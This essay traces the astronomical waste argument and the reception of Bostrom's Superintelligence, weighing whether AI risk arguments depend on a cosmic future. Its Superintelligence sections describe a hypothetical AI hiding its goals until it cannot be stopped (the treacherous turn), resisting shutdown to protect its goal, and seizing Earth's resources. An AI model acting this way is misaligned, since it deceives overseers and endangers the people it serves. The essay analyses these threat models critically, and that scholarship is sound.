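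The idea has come back in recent years, along with the phrase "a worthy successor", which Moravec used in *The Age of Robots* in 1993 for what humanity might produce. Daniel Faggella, who has campaigned for the idea, uses the phrase to mean a machine so capable and so morally valuable that we would prefer it to humanity as the one to decide the future. He requires it to be conscious, which at least makes the doubtful premise explicit. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that succession was inevitable, and that people could choose whether to see the machines as offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel answered that people would worry about handing power even to a generation of humans if they expected that generation to be Nazis. His point seems right, because how people choose to see the machines has no effect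 on what the machines are like.

The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner. One guest paraphrased the host as delighted to belong to the last generation that needed to think about having children biologically, since people could now upload their minds instead. Nobody has yet uploaded a human mind. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* argues more carefully that the strangeness of the future has never stopped people from identifying with the next generation, even if this one might be made of silicon. But it is uncertain whether silicon successors could feel anything, a doubt that parents never had about earlier generations.

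## The astronomical waste argument, 2002 to 2013

Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to a future among the stars but did not calculate what would be lost if it never came. Bostrom did so in 2003. He extended an argument about nuclear war made by two earlier writers, who had considered only the future of people on Earth.

### The last one percent

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1983 that anyone who puts a number on the loss from extinction should include the people who would never be born. He assumed that the population would stay constant, that people would live about a century, and that humanity would last ten million years, roughly as long as a successful species does. With five billion people alive at a time, 500 trillion people were still to come. By this measure, extinction was a million times worse than a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

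In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most readers to think the opposite. His reason was that civilization is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

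Parfit named two groups who could agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. Others would regret the end of progress in the sciences, the arts and justice. This second group can accept his conclusion without adding up future lives, much as Frick does. Neither group's reasoning depends on people settling another planet.

### Superintelligence in Bostrom's list of disasters

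Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* defined the term and divided such risks into four kinds. "Bangs" are sudden extinctions. In "crunches", humans live on but never become posthuman. In "shrieks", a posthuman world achieves only a narrow part of what is possible and desirable. In "whimpers", a posthuman world slowly loses the things we value.

Bostrom tried to rank the bangs by probability, and he put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Badly programmed superintelligence also appears among the shrieks, where it takes over and carries out the wrong goals.

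People who don't care about other galaxies can still want to avoid being killed by an AI that turns them into a calculator. Classifying the crunches as disasters depends much more on Bostrom's own values. If people lived comfortably on Earth for a billion years but technology stopped advancing, he would call that an existential disaster, while a reader who sees no need for humanity to become posthuman might call it a success.

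Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, and he proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok": maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids such a disaster. Even so, like Good in 1965, he wanted superintelligence early, because it could help people survive other dangers, particularly nanotechnology.

### From stars to lives per second

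Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* with the fact that stars are burning with nobody using their energy. He estimates how many people that energy could support in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He makes one estimate for minds running on computers and another for people with ordinary human bodies.

| | Simulated minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
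| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| Supported by each star | 10⁴² operations a second ÷ 10¹⁷ per mind = 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| Alive at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per century of delay | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

The fourth row follows from the third if each life lasts about a century. The last row is the fourth divided by the 3.2 billion seconds in a century. Bostrom rounded the first result up to 10²⁹ and described the second as over ten trillion.

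Some of the inputs are weak. The estimate of a star's computing power, for instance, comes from an unpublished manuscript. Bostrom said that only the huge size of the numbers mattered, and they would still be huge if they were a billion times smaller. But if simulated minds felt nothing, the left-hand column would be worth zero on his utilitarian assumptions. The calculation for biological humans avoids that problem. Both columns also rely on the assumption that no other civilization has claimed the stars. Bostrom stopped at the local supercluster partly because a larger region is more likely to include places that other civilizations have already settled.

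### Ten million years for one percentage point

So far the argument favors haste, because bringing colonization forward by one second would add at least ten trillion lives, which no ordinary charity could match. But Bostrom pointed out that humanity might never colonize space. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the date of colonization only by years or decades. A small change in the chance of colonizing space therefore matters more than a change in the date. He concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

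He gave no derivation, but a simple one reproduces the figure. Let *p* be the chance that colonization succeeds, *T* the number of years it would then last, and *v* the value of each year. Without a delay, the expected value is *pTv*. If a delay of *d* years raises the chance by one percentage point, the expected value becomes (*p* + 0.01)(*T* − *d*)*v*. The delay is worthwhile as long as

*d* < 0.01*T* / (*p* + 0.01).

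If *T* is a billion years, the limit is about 11 million years when *p* is 90% and nearly 20 million when *p* is 50%. It can't fall below 10 million years, because *p* + 0.01 can't be more than 1.

The value of each year, *v*, has dropped out of the formula, so the number of stars makes no difference to the choice between speed and safety. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would give the same answer as a supercluster full of simulated minds. The result does depend on a very long future and on counting people who might never exist. The supercluster's size matters when reducing existential risk is compared with causes such as poverty relief, whose benefits don't grow with the number of stars. On that comparison, Bostrom said that reducing existential risk should be a standard utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four".

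Ten million years is the longest delay a utilitarian should accept for a one-percentage-point gain in safety. The figure isn't advice to wait, because waiting might not improve safety at all. Other dangers also continue during a delay, as in Good's Cold War. If they carry a 1% chance of extinction per century, a century of delay cancels the whole gain.

### Utilitarians who count only existing people

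Bostrom gave separate advice to utilitarians with a person-affecting view. In principle, they could also care about future people who will exist whatever we choose. But almost any large choice changes who meets whom and which children they have, so there are hardly any such people, and in practice these utilitarians care only about the people alive now.

If none of those people will live long enough to benefit from space colonization, each would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction, a little more than Lewis later estimated. Bostrom put this in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, and called the reduction of existential risk "very important but not completely dominating". On this view, which problem a person should work on would depend on what they were well placed to do.

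Bostrom then argued that they shouldn't rule out living that long. A singularity or a breakthrough against aging might come within their lifetimes, and forecasts about technology had been too unreliable to justify putting the chance below about 1%. A 1% chance of living a billion years has an expected value of ten million years, or 250,000 times the 40 years they would otherwise lose. The argument works only if extra years keep their value. He admitted that extra money soon stops making people much happier, but thought that longer life and greater mental powers might be different.

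On these assumptions, people with a person-affecting view have an enormous stake in colonization, but they must be alive when it happens, so they should care about speed as well as safety. About 1% of the world's people die every sixteen months. If survival is already likely and everyone still living when the technology arrives receives the long life, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of roughly sixteen months on this view, compared with ten million years for a total utilitarian.

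Bostrom said that the person-affecting utilitarian should accept "a modified version" of his conclusion, a phrase that understates the difference. He had already come across the problem in 2002, when he wrote that if a desirable future had to include most of the people then alive, even a smooth arrival of the posthuman world eighty years later would be a major existential risk. He left the question open and returned to it in 2026 with a detailed model of when to build superintelligence.

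### The stake in Yudkowsky's chapter

*Astronomical Waste* does not mention AI as a danger. It comes closest when it discusses the singularity, which it treats as something that might keep present people alive. Peter (2007), in a blog post of the same name, took the paper as a reason to think more about AI and asteroid impacts.

The fullest early account of the danger from AI drew on a different concern, that people would destroy the Earth by mistake. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky wrote that few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, but that they might press such a button if they were confident it did something else.

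Most of the chapter explains how such a mistake could happen. People expect other minds to resemble their own, although two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Programmers could also train a machine on ambiguous examples. Yudkowsky discussed a proposal to teach machines to recognize human happiness, partly from facial expressions, and to value it. While such a machine was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but a superintelligent version might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The galactic scale makes the example more vivid, but a machine that filled only the Earth would also kill the people who built it.

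He also thought the change might come too suddenly for anyone to correct the error. If each self-improvement leads on average to 0.9994 more, one improvement produces about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. If each leads to 1.0006 more, the process can keep growing. He took these figures from the first nuclear reactor, where physicists added material steadily and the reaction took off once it passed a threshold. The comparison partly answers the objection to Good that improvements might get harder to find, since a small difference in difficulty could decide the outcome, but it gives no reason to think that AI would be above the threshold.

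Yudkowsky's own reasons for caring were grander. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a September 2008 essay, he recalled growing up to treasure the Future as "that one most precious thing, far more important than my own life". He had once thought it was indestructible. A reader could accept everything in the chapter about how programmers might fail without valuing the future this way.

Other writing from the same circle also addressed the more immediate stake of human survival. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described their institute's aim as lowering the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom wrote in *The Future of Humanity*, citing Yudkowsky's chapter, that superintelligent machines could determine humanity's future "and whether we shall have one".

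### A millionth of a percentage point

Bostrom restated his case in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He now presented maxipok as a rule for people acting out of "impersonal" concern for humankind. The word "impersonal" was not in his 2002 statement of the rule. He also mentioned reasons to reduce existential risk that don't depend on adding up lives, such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations left us.

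His lowest estimate assumed that humanity would stay on Earth, with a billion people alive at a time for a billion years, each living a century, which makes 10¹⁶ lives. For a civilization that spread through space and ran minds on computers, he estimated 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, and he raised that to 10⁵⁸ a year later.

Even on the lowest estimate, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth a hundred million lives. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the same cut is worth 82 lives. Funding it might still be a good use of money, depending on the price, but it would have to compete with other ways of saving 82 people.

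Bostrom's next example works only if future people count. He gave the estimate of 10⁵² future lives only a 1% chance of being right and considered cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. He valued this cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, though his own figures give 10³⁰. If only people alive today count, the same cut is worth less than a billionth of one life.

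It is reasonable to distrust a method when an error by a factor of ten billion doesn't change its conclusion. Bostrom had described this difficulty in *Pascal's Mugging*, a short 2009 dialogue in which an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an immense reward in return. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

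One response, ignoring very small probabilities, has awkward results when many people act. If a million donors each cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, together they cut it by a full point, which is worth 82 million present lives. Yet none of them would give anything if each ignored their own contribution as too small to matter.

A better objection is that nobody can know whether an effect as small as 10⁻²⁰ is positive or negative. A grant for AI safety might slightly lower the risk by training a careful researcher, or slightly raise it if that researcher later helps a company build more powerful systems. If we can't compare these possibilities to twenty decimal places, multiplying by 10⁵² magnifies our uncertainty along with the benefit. The objection is much weaker against a program with a believable chance of cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, because protecting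 people alive today is already a strong reason to support such a program.

### Shaping the future without preventing extinction

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, was more careful about probabilities. Where Bostrom had written in 2003 that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of colonization would outweigh any effect on its date, Beckstead's version assumes that some actions reduce existential risk "in not-ridiculously-small ways". It then runs as follows:

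1. Humanity's future influence is astronomically large in expectation, and so is the value of the future.
2. What matters most is therefore to maximize humanity's long-term potential.
3. Some actions reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. So the best action is mainly the one that reduces existential risk the most.

Beckstead objected to the last step because people can also change how good a surviving civilization will be. He called any lasting shift in how the future unfolds a "trajectory change", and preventing extinction is only an extreme example. The writing of the US Constitution was also a trajectory change, because a different group of men could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is hard to change.

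The arithmetic supports him. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilization would achieve 80% of what it could, then raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.8 points of expected value, while raising achievement by one point adds 0.9. Which is the better goal depends on how hard each increase would be to achieve. The size of the universe doesn't affect the comparison because it multiplies both gains equally.

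Beckstead thought this favored broad efforts, such as improving education, science and politics, because nobody can predict which particular events will have lasting effects. But if nobody can foresee how better schooling will affect the world in a million years, it is also hard to claim that it will do more good than work on a specific danger.

Bostrom replied that a permanent and radically worse future already counts as an existential catastrophe, and that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until it says only "do what is best". He thought his concept was most useful if likely futures were either very good or very bad, and less useful if they were spread evenly in between. He also suggested that many reasonably good civilizations would approach the best path over time. Beckstead agreed that this was a key question but saw no grounds for high confidence in Bostrom's answer.

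Whether good civilizations correct their own mistakes affects what people should want from AI developers. If they do, it may be enough to build a superintelligence that avoids disaster. Otherwise, a superintelligence that kept everyone alive but permanently locked in the values of a single company or decade could waste much of the future.

### Whether more lives are better

Bostrom had tried to make the argument appeal to non-utilitarians by allowing that a good life might include friendship, noble character or beauty as well as happiness. But a broader account of what makes a life good doesn't show that there is a reason to create more good lives.

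Others doubted that future lives would be good. Peter considered the objection that growing populations might leave people with lives barely worth living, and thought the chance of this would have to be well above 50% to change philanthropic priorities much. That seems right for lives just above neutral, since a 50% chance of a worthless future only halves an enormous expected value. But if future lives were full of suffering, as bad as good lives are good, and both futures were equally large, a chance of misery above 50% would make the expected value of the future negative.

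A 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project, *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, offered a way to avoid the dispute about creating people. The argument can take the number of future people as given and focus on how well they live. If humanity is going to last for a very long time anyway, the importance of making its future go well grows roughly in line with the number of people who will live in it. Someone who sees nothing good in creating extra people could accept this argument.

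This gives such a person a reason to care which values a superintelligence would lock in, but not a reason to prevent extinction for the sake of future generations, because after extinction those generations would never exist and so could not be worse off. It also does not apply to someone who holds the strict person-affecting view that Bostrom described, which in practice counts only people alive now.

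## Does Superintelligence (2014) depend on the cosmic endowment?

In his papers from 2002 to 2013, Bostrom discussed superintelligence as one danger among several. His bestseller *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) is entirely about it. In the book, he argues in detail that a machine might kill everyone, and he gives his largest estimate of how many people might one day live. Readers have disagreed about whether the argument depends on the estimate.

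Betz (2017) mapped the premises and conclusions of the book's central argument in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*. In his version, the machine only needs to be able to take control of the Earth's resources, including people. James Fodor, in a long critique of the book, thought Bostrom's argument depended critically on the claim that a superintelligence would probably capture most of the cosmic endowment. If Fodor is right, anyone who doubts that machines will settle other galaxies has a reason to doubt the danger. Betz's version is closer to what Bostrom wrote about the danger, but Bostrom's advice about what to do depends much more on the cosmic endowment.

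### The argument of chapter 8

Bostrom draws the argument together in two pages at the start of chapter 8. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it can impose its goals on the world.
2. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal. Unless its builders make a special effort, it may have a simple and inhuman one, such as calculating the digits of pi.
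3. Most such goals give it a reason to acquire as many resources as possible and to eliminate threats.
4. People consist of useful atoms, need local resources to stay alive, and might be a threat.
5. So humanity could quickly become extinct.

Bostrom calls this the outline of an argument and admits that it has loose ends.

The second premise rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant machine could therefore want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom's main reason for thinking such goals likely was that a programmer can easily write code that counts digits of pi, while nobody knows how to write code that measures human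 flourishing. This reason is weaker now, because developers train their systems on human writing and human feedback instead of writing a goal in code. But training may also fail to produce the goals that developers want.

Fodor objected that people reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up, as when they change religion, so a superintelligence might do the same. He also thought any machine clever enough to outwit the whole world would have the common sense to see that its makers never wanted the universe turned into paperclips. A machine without common sense might pursue paperclips mindlessly, he argued, but it would be too limited to take over.

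Bostrom had anticipated the point about common sense. A machine can understand what its programmers intended without sharing their purpose. Suppose they tell it to make people happy, and it decides to put electrodes in people's brains. It may understand that the programmers didn't mean this, but its goal is still the one they gave it, and it will use that understanding to keep them from switching it off too early. Similarly, people know that sexual desire evolved because it leads to children, and they use contraception anyway. Fodor's point about reflection is harder to dismiss, because Bostrom gives reasons why a machine would usually protect its goals but can't show that every capable mind would.

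The third premise rests on the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom lists five things that would help with almost any goal: staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. For example, the machine that counts sand can't finish if somebody turns it off. He allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for a machine that can't turn extra resources into anything useful, or that faces rivals as strong as itself. The third premise is therefore most convincing if the first is true and the machine has no equals.

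Several early critics attacked the first premise, which belongs to the factual half of the argument. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a generally admiring review, collected some of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many separate mental tasks, so no single improvement would raise all of it and there is no plausible way for one project to outpace the rest of the world. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, thought that growing complexity might stop machines at roughly the human level. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review is quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group, doubted that much more intelligence must bring much more power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether an elephant and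 a mouse might be a better comparison.

Bostrom also argues that the builders may not notice that something is wrong in time to stop, because of what he calls the "treacherous turn". A weak machine with a goal its builders would hate has a reason to behave well, because they will then trust it and release it. It reveals its goal only once nobody can stop it, so safe and dangerous machines would both be expected to behave well in tests. He imagines decades in which driverless cars and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People conclude that smarter machines are safer, and the evidence supports this conclusion until a machine becomes smart enough to deceive them.

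None of these steps involves the value of future lives. The people who die in step 5 are those alive when the machine acts. Bostrom's preface also draws its comparison from life on Earth. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and our fate would likewise depend on the machines.

### From extinction to existential catastrophe

The chapter's argument ends in human extinction, but Bostrom's question is whether the default outcome is an existential catastrophe. He had essentially kept his 2002 definition of that term, so a machine that killed everyone would arguably cause one only if the machine's own future was worth little.

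Bostrom clearly thinks that it would be. A few pages later he describes such a catastrophe as a future "mostly void of whatever we have reason to value". Most readers will agree that a universe devoted to calculating pi would be a poor replacement for humanity. But this is an additional judgment, and it adds the lost future to the conclusion. Someone who cares only about people now alive can stop at step 5 and still have strong reason to be alarmed.

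The definition also covers cases that the five steps leave out. In an endnote, Bostrom adds the risk that humanity survives in a very poor state or squanders most of its potential.

### How Bostrom arrives at 10⁵⁸ lives

In chapter 6, Bostrom discusses how much a superintelligence without rivals could do. It could settle much of the reachable universe by launching just one self-copying probe. Box 7 in that chapter estimates how much computing the matter and energy there could support, and the huge number of human lives that would allow.

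| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Stars that probes could reach at 99% of the speed of light | 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Power from a star like the Sun | 10²⁶ watts |
| Computing this power could run | 10⁴⁷ operations a second |
| Computing from all the reachable stars | 10⁶⁷ operations a second |
| Time for which a typical star shines | 10¹⁸ seconds |
| Total computing | 10⁸⁵ operations |
| Needed to run one human mind for a century | 10²⁷ operations |
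| Number of lives | 10⁵⁸ |

The second row assumes that machines surround each star and collect nearly all of its light. The third assumes that computers run close to a physical limit on efficiency. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 10²⁶ watts could power a little under 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. The last two rows concern whole brain emulations, detailed computer copies of human brains.

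Bostrom describes 10⁵⁸ lives as a minimum, because a civilization could do more computing if it waited for the universe to cool. But the estimate assumes the faster of his two probe speeds. At half the speed of light, probes could reach only 6 × 10¹⁸ stars, about 3% as many, and the number of lives would fall in proportion.

Whether the emulations would have experiences makes a much bigger difference. For people with ordinary bodies, Bostrom supposes that a tenth of the stars have a suitable planet, each with a billion inhabitants for a billion years. This gives about 10³⁵ lives, and huge rotating space habitats could raise the total to 10⁴³. Any higher figure depends on digital minds. In an endnote to a later discussion of suffering in such minds, Bostrom says that which of them would be conscious matters there but is irrelevant to many other parts of the book. The argument in chapter 8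 is one of those parts, since a machine can kill people whether or not it feels anything.

Bostrom ends the box by representing the happiness of each life as a single teardrop. The tears could refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia, and he says it is really important to make sure that they "truly are tears of joy". This appeals to the value of future lives. But chapter 8 does not use the number 10⁵⁸, and its first premise would be just as strong if the right number were a billion.

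### Appetite, patience and compromise

Bostrom also uses the cosmic endowment to show why even a machine with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. He argues that a machine whose goal concerned only its home planet could still use the rest of the universe to build computers that planned better, or defenses that made the planet safer. Acquiring all these resources would take very little effort, since one successful probe would be enough to start the process.

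The cosmic endowment makes a machine's goals sound more impressive, but a machine could be dangerous just by taking more of the Earth than people can spare. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the machine doesn't attack people. It covers the planet with solar panels, nuclear reactors and computing centers within days or weeks, and people die because they have nowhere left to live. Some of the installations launch rockets, but people would die even if none did.

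Elsewhere the endowment is a reason for patience. Bostrom argues that humanity already has the abilities it needs to reach the stars eventually, provided that it is united, patient and careful about existential risks. Because natural dangers such as asteroids are small over the relevant period, a united humanity could put off dangerous technologies, including machine intelligence, while it improved its education and decision-making. Bostrom immediately points out that humanity is not united, so this is more a standard of comparison than a plan.

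In chapter 13, on what values to give a machine, the size of the universe makes compromise easier. Bostrom considers building a machine that does whatever is morally right. If the right thing is to create as much pleasure as possible, the machine might turn the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure with the greatest efficiency. Human brains are not efficient at this, so maximizing the universe's total pleasure would probably lead to human extinction.

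Bostrom would rather keep the Milky Way for humans and animals and let the machine have the other galaxies. This would lose only a very small fraction of the total pleasure, and people would keep the chance of long and rich lives. He admits that preferring this means not always putting morality first. The passage is good evidence that he cared about the survival of existing people for reasons beyond its contribution to a cosmic total.

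Bostrom makes a similar case for sharing the benefits of superintelligence. Most people would prefer one galaxy for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, so they should agree to share instead of fighting to be first. He says that the observable universe contains more than one empty galaxy for each person alive. In an endnote, however, he estimates that anyone travelling even at the speed of light could reach only about 6 billion. Among 8.2 billion people, that is roughly three quarters of a galaxy each, which should still be enough.

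Because there is "plenty to go around", Bostrom also advises designers to aim for a reliable machine and not to worry about getting every detail right. This is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic of Box 7, by which a careless design that wasted 1% of the endowment would lose 10⁵⁶ lives. Bostrom recognizes that a billion galaxies are worth a billion times as much as one to a utilitarian, but he expects ordinary selfish wishes to be much easier to satisfy. The case for compromise relies on those ordinary wishes. It would still have some force if the machine brought only great wealth on Earth, because greater wealth makes sharing easier.

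### What if somebody else is already there?

Fodor had two objections to the idea that a superintelligence would colonize the universe. One relies on Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. If a machine can have almost any goal, it can have one that rules out expansion, such as preserving unspoiled nature or staying inside the solar system, and developers might well choose such a goal. Bostrom's remarks about the usefulness of extra resources don't answer this, because a machine that objects to expansion has a reason not to collect them. Such a machine could still be dangerous to people, since one devoted to unspoiled nature might object to the presence of eight billion humans.

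The other objection concerns aliens. Bostrom assumes in Box 7 that the observable universe contains no other civilizations, and he repeats the condition elsewhere without discussing how likely it is. Fodor thought the universe was so old and so large that humans were very unlikely to be the first to reach space, so a machine from Earth would probably meet competitors and most of the endowment would never have been available to humanity.

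Bostrom should have discussed this, but the objection still leaves the numbers very large. The large number of planets doesn't show that aliens exist, because nobody knows how small the chance of intelligent life is on each one. Even if there were only a 1% chance that the universe was empty of aliens, the expected number of lives would be 10⁵⁶. If aliens held everything outside our solar system, the Sun alone could support about 10³⁸ emulated lives on Bostrom's assumptions, which should still matter to anyone who was moved by his figure of 10⁵⁸.

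Competition from aliens is a different and more serious problem for the argument from cosmic stakes. If aliens would fill the galaxies with happy lives, the loss from human extinction would be only the difference in value between our future and theirs. Viewed impersonally, our descendants' lives matter no more than equally happy alien lives. The loss could therefore be fairly small, even if the endowment is as large as Bostrom said.

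People on Earth would be no safer in either case. Fodor accepted that an out-of-control machine could do great harm here and might spread to nearby stars. That is all step 5 requires, so his critique of cosmic expansion does not weaken the argument for the danger.

### Whose interests decide how fast to go?

In chapter 14, Bostrom turns from the danger to strategy, and his advice begins to depend on what he takes to be at stake. He names both the impersonal and the person-affecting perspectives. He reasons first from the impersonal one, which values the creation of happy lives, and later asks what changes when he gives weight to existing people.

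From the impersonal perspective, when superintelligence arrives matters mainly because it affects existential risk. Bostrom repeats his earlier reason for haste, that superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, and adds that nanotechnology would not protect them from superintelligence. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% from superintelligence and 10% from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first and removes the other danger, humanity has an 80% chance of survival. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the chance is 72% (0.9 × 0.8).

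However, this assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. Bostrom gives strong reasons to think the risk would fall over several decades. Researchers had only recently begun to study how to control such a machine, and they would have more time to make progress if it arrived later. People might also become better at cooperating and at thinking about unlikely disasters.

Bostrom supports this by distinguishing two kinds of risk. A "state risk" grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation, like the risk to a soldier who keeps his head above the parapet. A "step risk" comes from a single transition, and hurrying may not reduce it, just as running through a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Superintelligence might be a step risk. Bostrom judged the state risks of the time to be low, so a ten-year delay would add little danger and might leave humanity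 much better prepared. For the same reason, he tentatively concluded that faster progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

The person-affecting perspective leads to the opposite conclusion, for much the same reason as in 2003. Existing people can gain a very long life only if the technology arrives before they die. Bostrom therefore concludes that faster hardware is desirable for them, and he thinks any increase in existential risk would probably matter less to them than the better chance of living to see an intelligence explosion.

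That last judgment depends on how large the danger is, and chapter 8 suggests that it could be very large. Suppose that superintelligence either kills everyone or gives a very long life to everyone still living. About 7% of the people alive today will die in the next ten years. If a machine built now has a 50% chance of killing everyone, waiting ten years benefits present people as long as it raises the chance of survival from 50% to more than about 54%. If the chance of disaster is only 5%, even perfect safety would not make up for the deaths during the wait. Taking chapter 8 seriously therefore weakens the case that haste benefits present people.

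The two perspectives differ much less on safety work that doesn't slow anything down. Present and future people both gain if researchers learn how to control the machine before somebody builds it. The perspectives also differ less on parts of Bostrom's discussion of races. In his model, several teams compete, and whatever a team puts into safety it can't put into speed. If the teams are equally capable, the one that puts the least into safety wins, so they all end up putting in nothing. The race becomes more dangerous with more teams and less dangerous if the teams have a stake in each other's success. Such a race is a bad way to build a machine that could kill everyone, even if future lives aren't counted.

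He also argues that fairness requires sharing the benefits with everyone, because a project to build superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it. But he favors collaboration partly because it reduces haste, which a person-affecting reader who expected the machine to be safe might consider a drawback.

### Importance, priority and the early reception

There is a strong case that the book's argument about the danger stands without the cosmic endowment. Two early pieces on the book described the danger as a threat to humanity's survival. Brundage wrote of catastrophic risks to humanity and of outcomes ranging from the end of poverty and disease to human extinction this century. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a profile of Bostrom for *The New Yorker*, introduced the danger as the possibility that humanity was "engineering its own extinction".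 He wrote that Bostrom's fears, in their simplest form, were of being outmatched by a smarter competitor.

Khatchadourian brought up the far future when he wrote about Bostrom himself. He described Bostrom's years among transhumanists who hoped to defeat death and colonize the universe, and an institute where people discussed the best structure for an empire in space. This background may explain why Bostrom wrote the book, but finding the space empires silly doesn't refute any of the five steps.

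The strongest case that the book depends on the cosmic endowment concerns its priorities. In the closing sentence, Bostrom calls reducing existential risk, and reaching a future that makes "compassionate and jubilant use" of the cosmic endowment, our principal moral priority, adding in brackets "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". The qualification matters because reducing existential risk comes first only if the people who might live later count for a great deal. Superintelligence might still be the most important thing that ever happens for people now alive, because it could kill them or give them enormously long lives.

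Brundage's review shows that a reader can accept that superintelligence is dangerous without agreeing that it is the most important problem. He thought Bostrom had demolished the view that we can safely ignore superintelligence, and agreed that the problem deserved serious research at once. But he said only that an intelligence explosion was well worth studying, though "not necessarily" what Bostrom had called "the essential task of our age". He also suggested that governing existing AI more democratically might matter whether or not superintelligence arrived.

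## Popular books on AI risk, 2013 to 2017

Around the time of *Superintelligence*, several authors explained the danger of advanced AI to general readers. Some focused on whether people would survive and stay in charge. The physicist Max Tegmark covered that too, but he also gave a chapter to the next billion years and beyond, so his book is a good test of whether advice about AI safety depends on claims about a cosmic future.

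### Survival and the steering wheel

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era* in 2013. For the chapter on Good, he drove to Blacksburg, Virginia, where Good had taught, and interviewed Good's friends. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and companion for thirty years, surprised Barrat by saying that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Good's papers confirmed this, since he had written in them that "survival" should become "extinction".

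Barrat writes that Good knew something about "existential risk" because he was a Jew fighting the Nazis and his father had escaped pogroms in Poland. The story does not involve the cosmic future, and Barrat uses the term more loosely than Bostrom does, since the danger was to one people rather than to all intelligent life from Earth.

Barrat himself worries about control. Good wrote his 1965 paper after studying artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units. People can see a network's inputs and outputs, but they don't understand what happens in between. Barrat concludes that nobody can ever verify that these systems are safe. That conclusion is too strong, because doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked, and they still learned a lot about its dangers from experience. Experience is less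 reassuring if a machine behaves well only because people are watching, but then the problem is the machine's goals as well as our poor understanding of it.

A Roanoke College course page that collects quotations from the book includes several about control, competition and extinction, and none about space.

Stuart Armstrong wrote the short book *Smarter Than Us* (2014) at the request of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of superintelligence. In its summary of the book, the institute tells readers to forget "lumbering Terminators". It says that humans steer the future through cleverness rather than strength or speed, and that once machines are cleverer, "we'll be handing them the steering wheel".

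The institute's summary of Armstrong's book describes machines taking over the steering from humans. People could survive that, so it describes disempowerment and not necessarily extinction. How bad it would be depends on where the machines steer, so the institute then asks whether people can instruct them to steer as people wish. That question matters even to someone who cares only about the next thirty years. According to the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, Armstrong's research also covered the long-term potential of intelligent life. The summary leaves that out, but that may reflect what the institute expected to attract readers more than what Armstrong valued most.

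### Twelve ways things could turn out

Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, describes twelve possible aftermaths of the race to build machines with human-level general intelligence.

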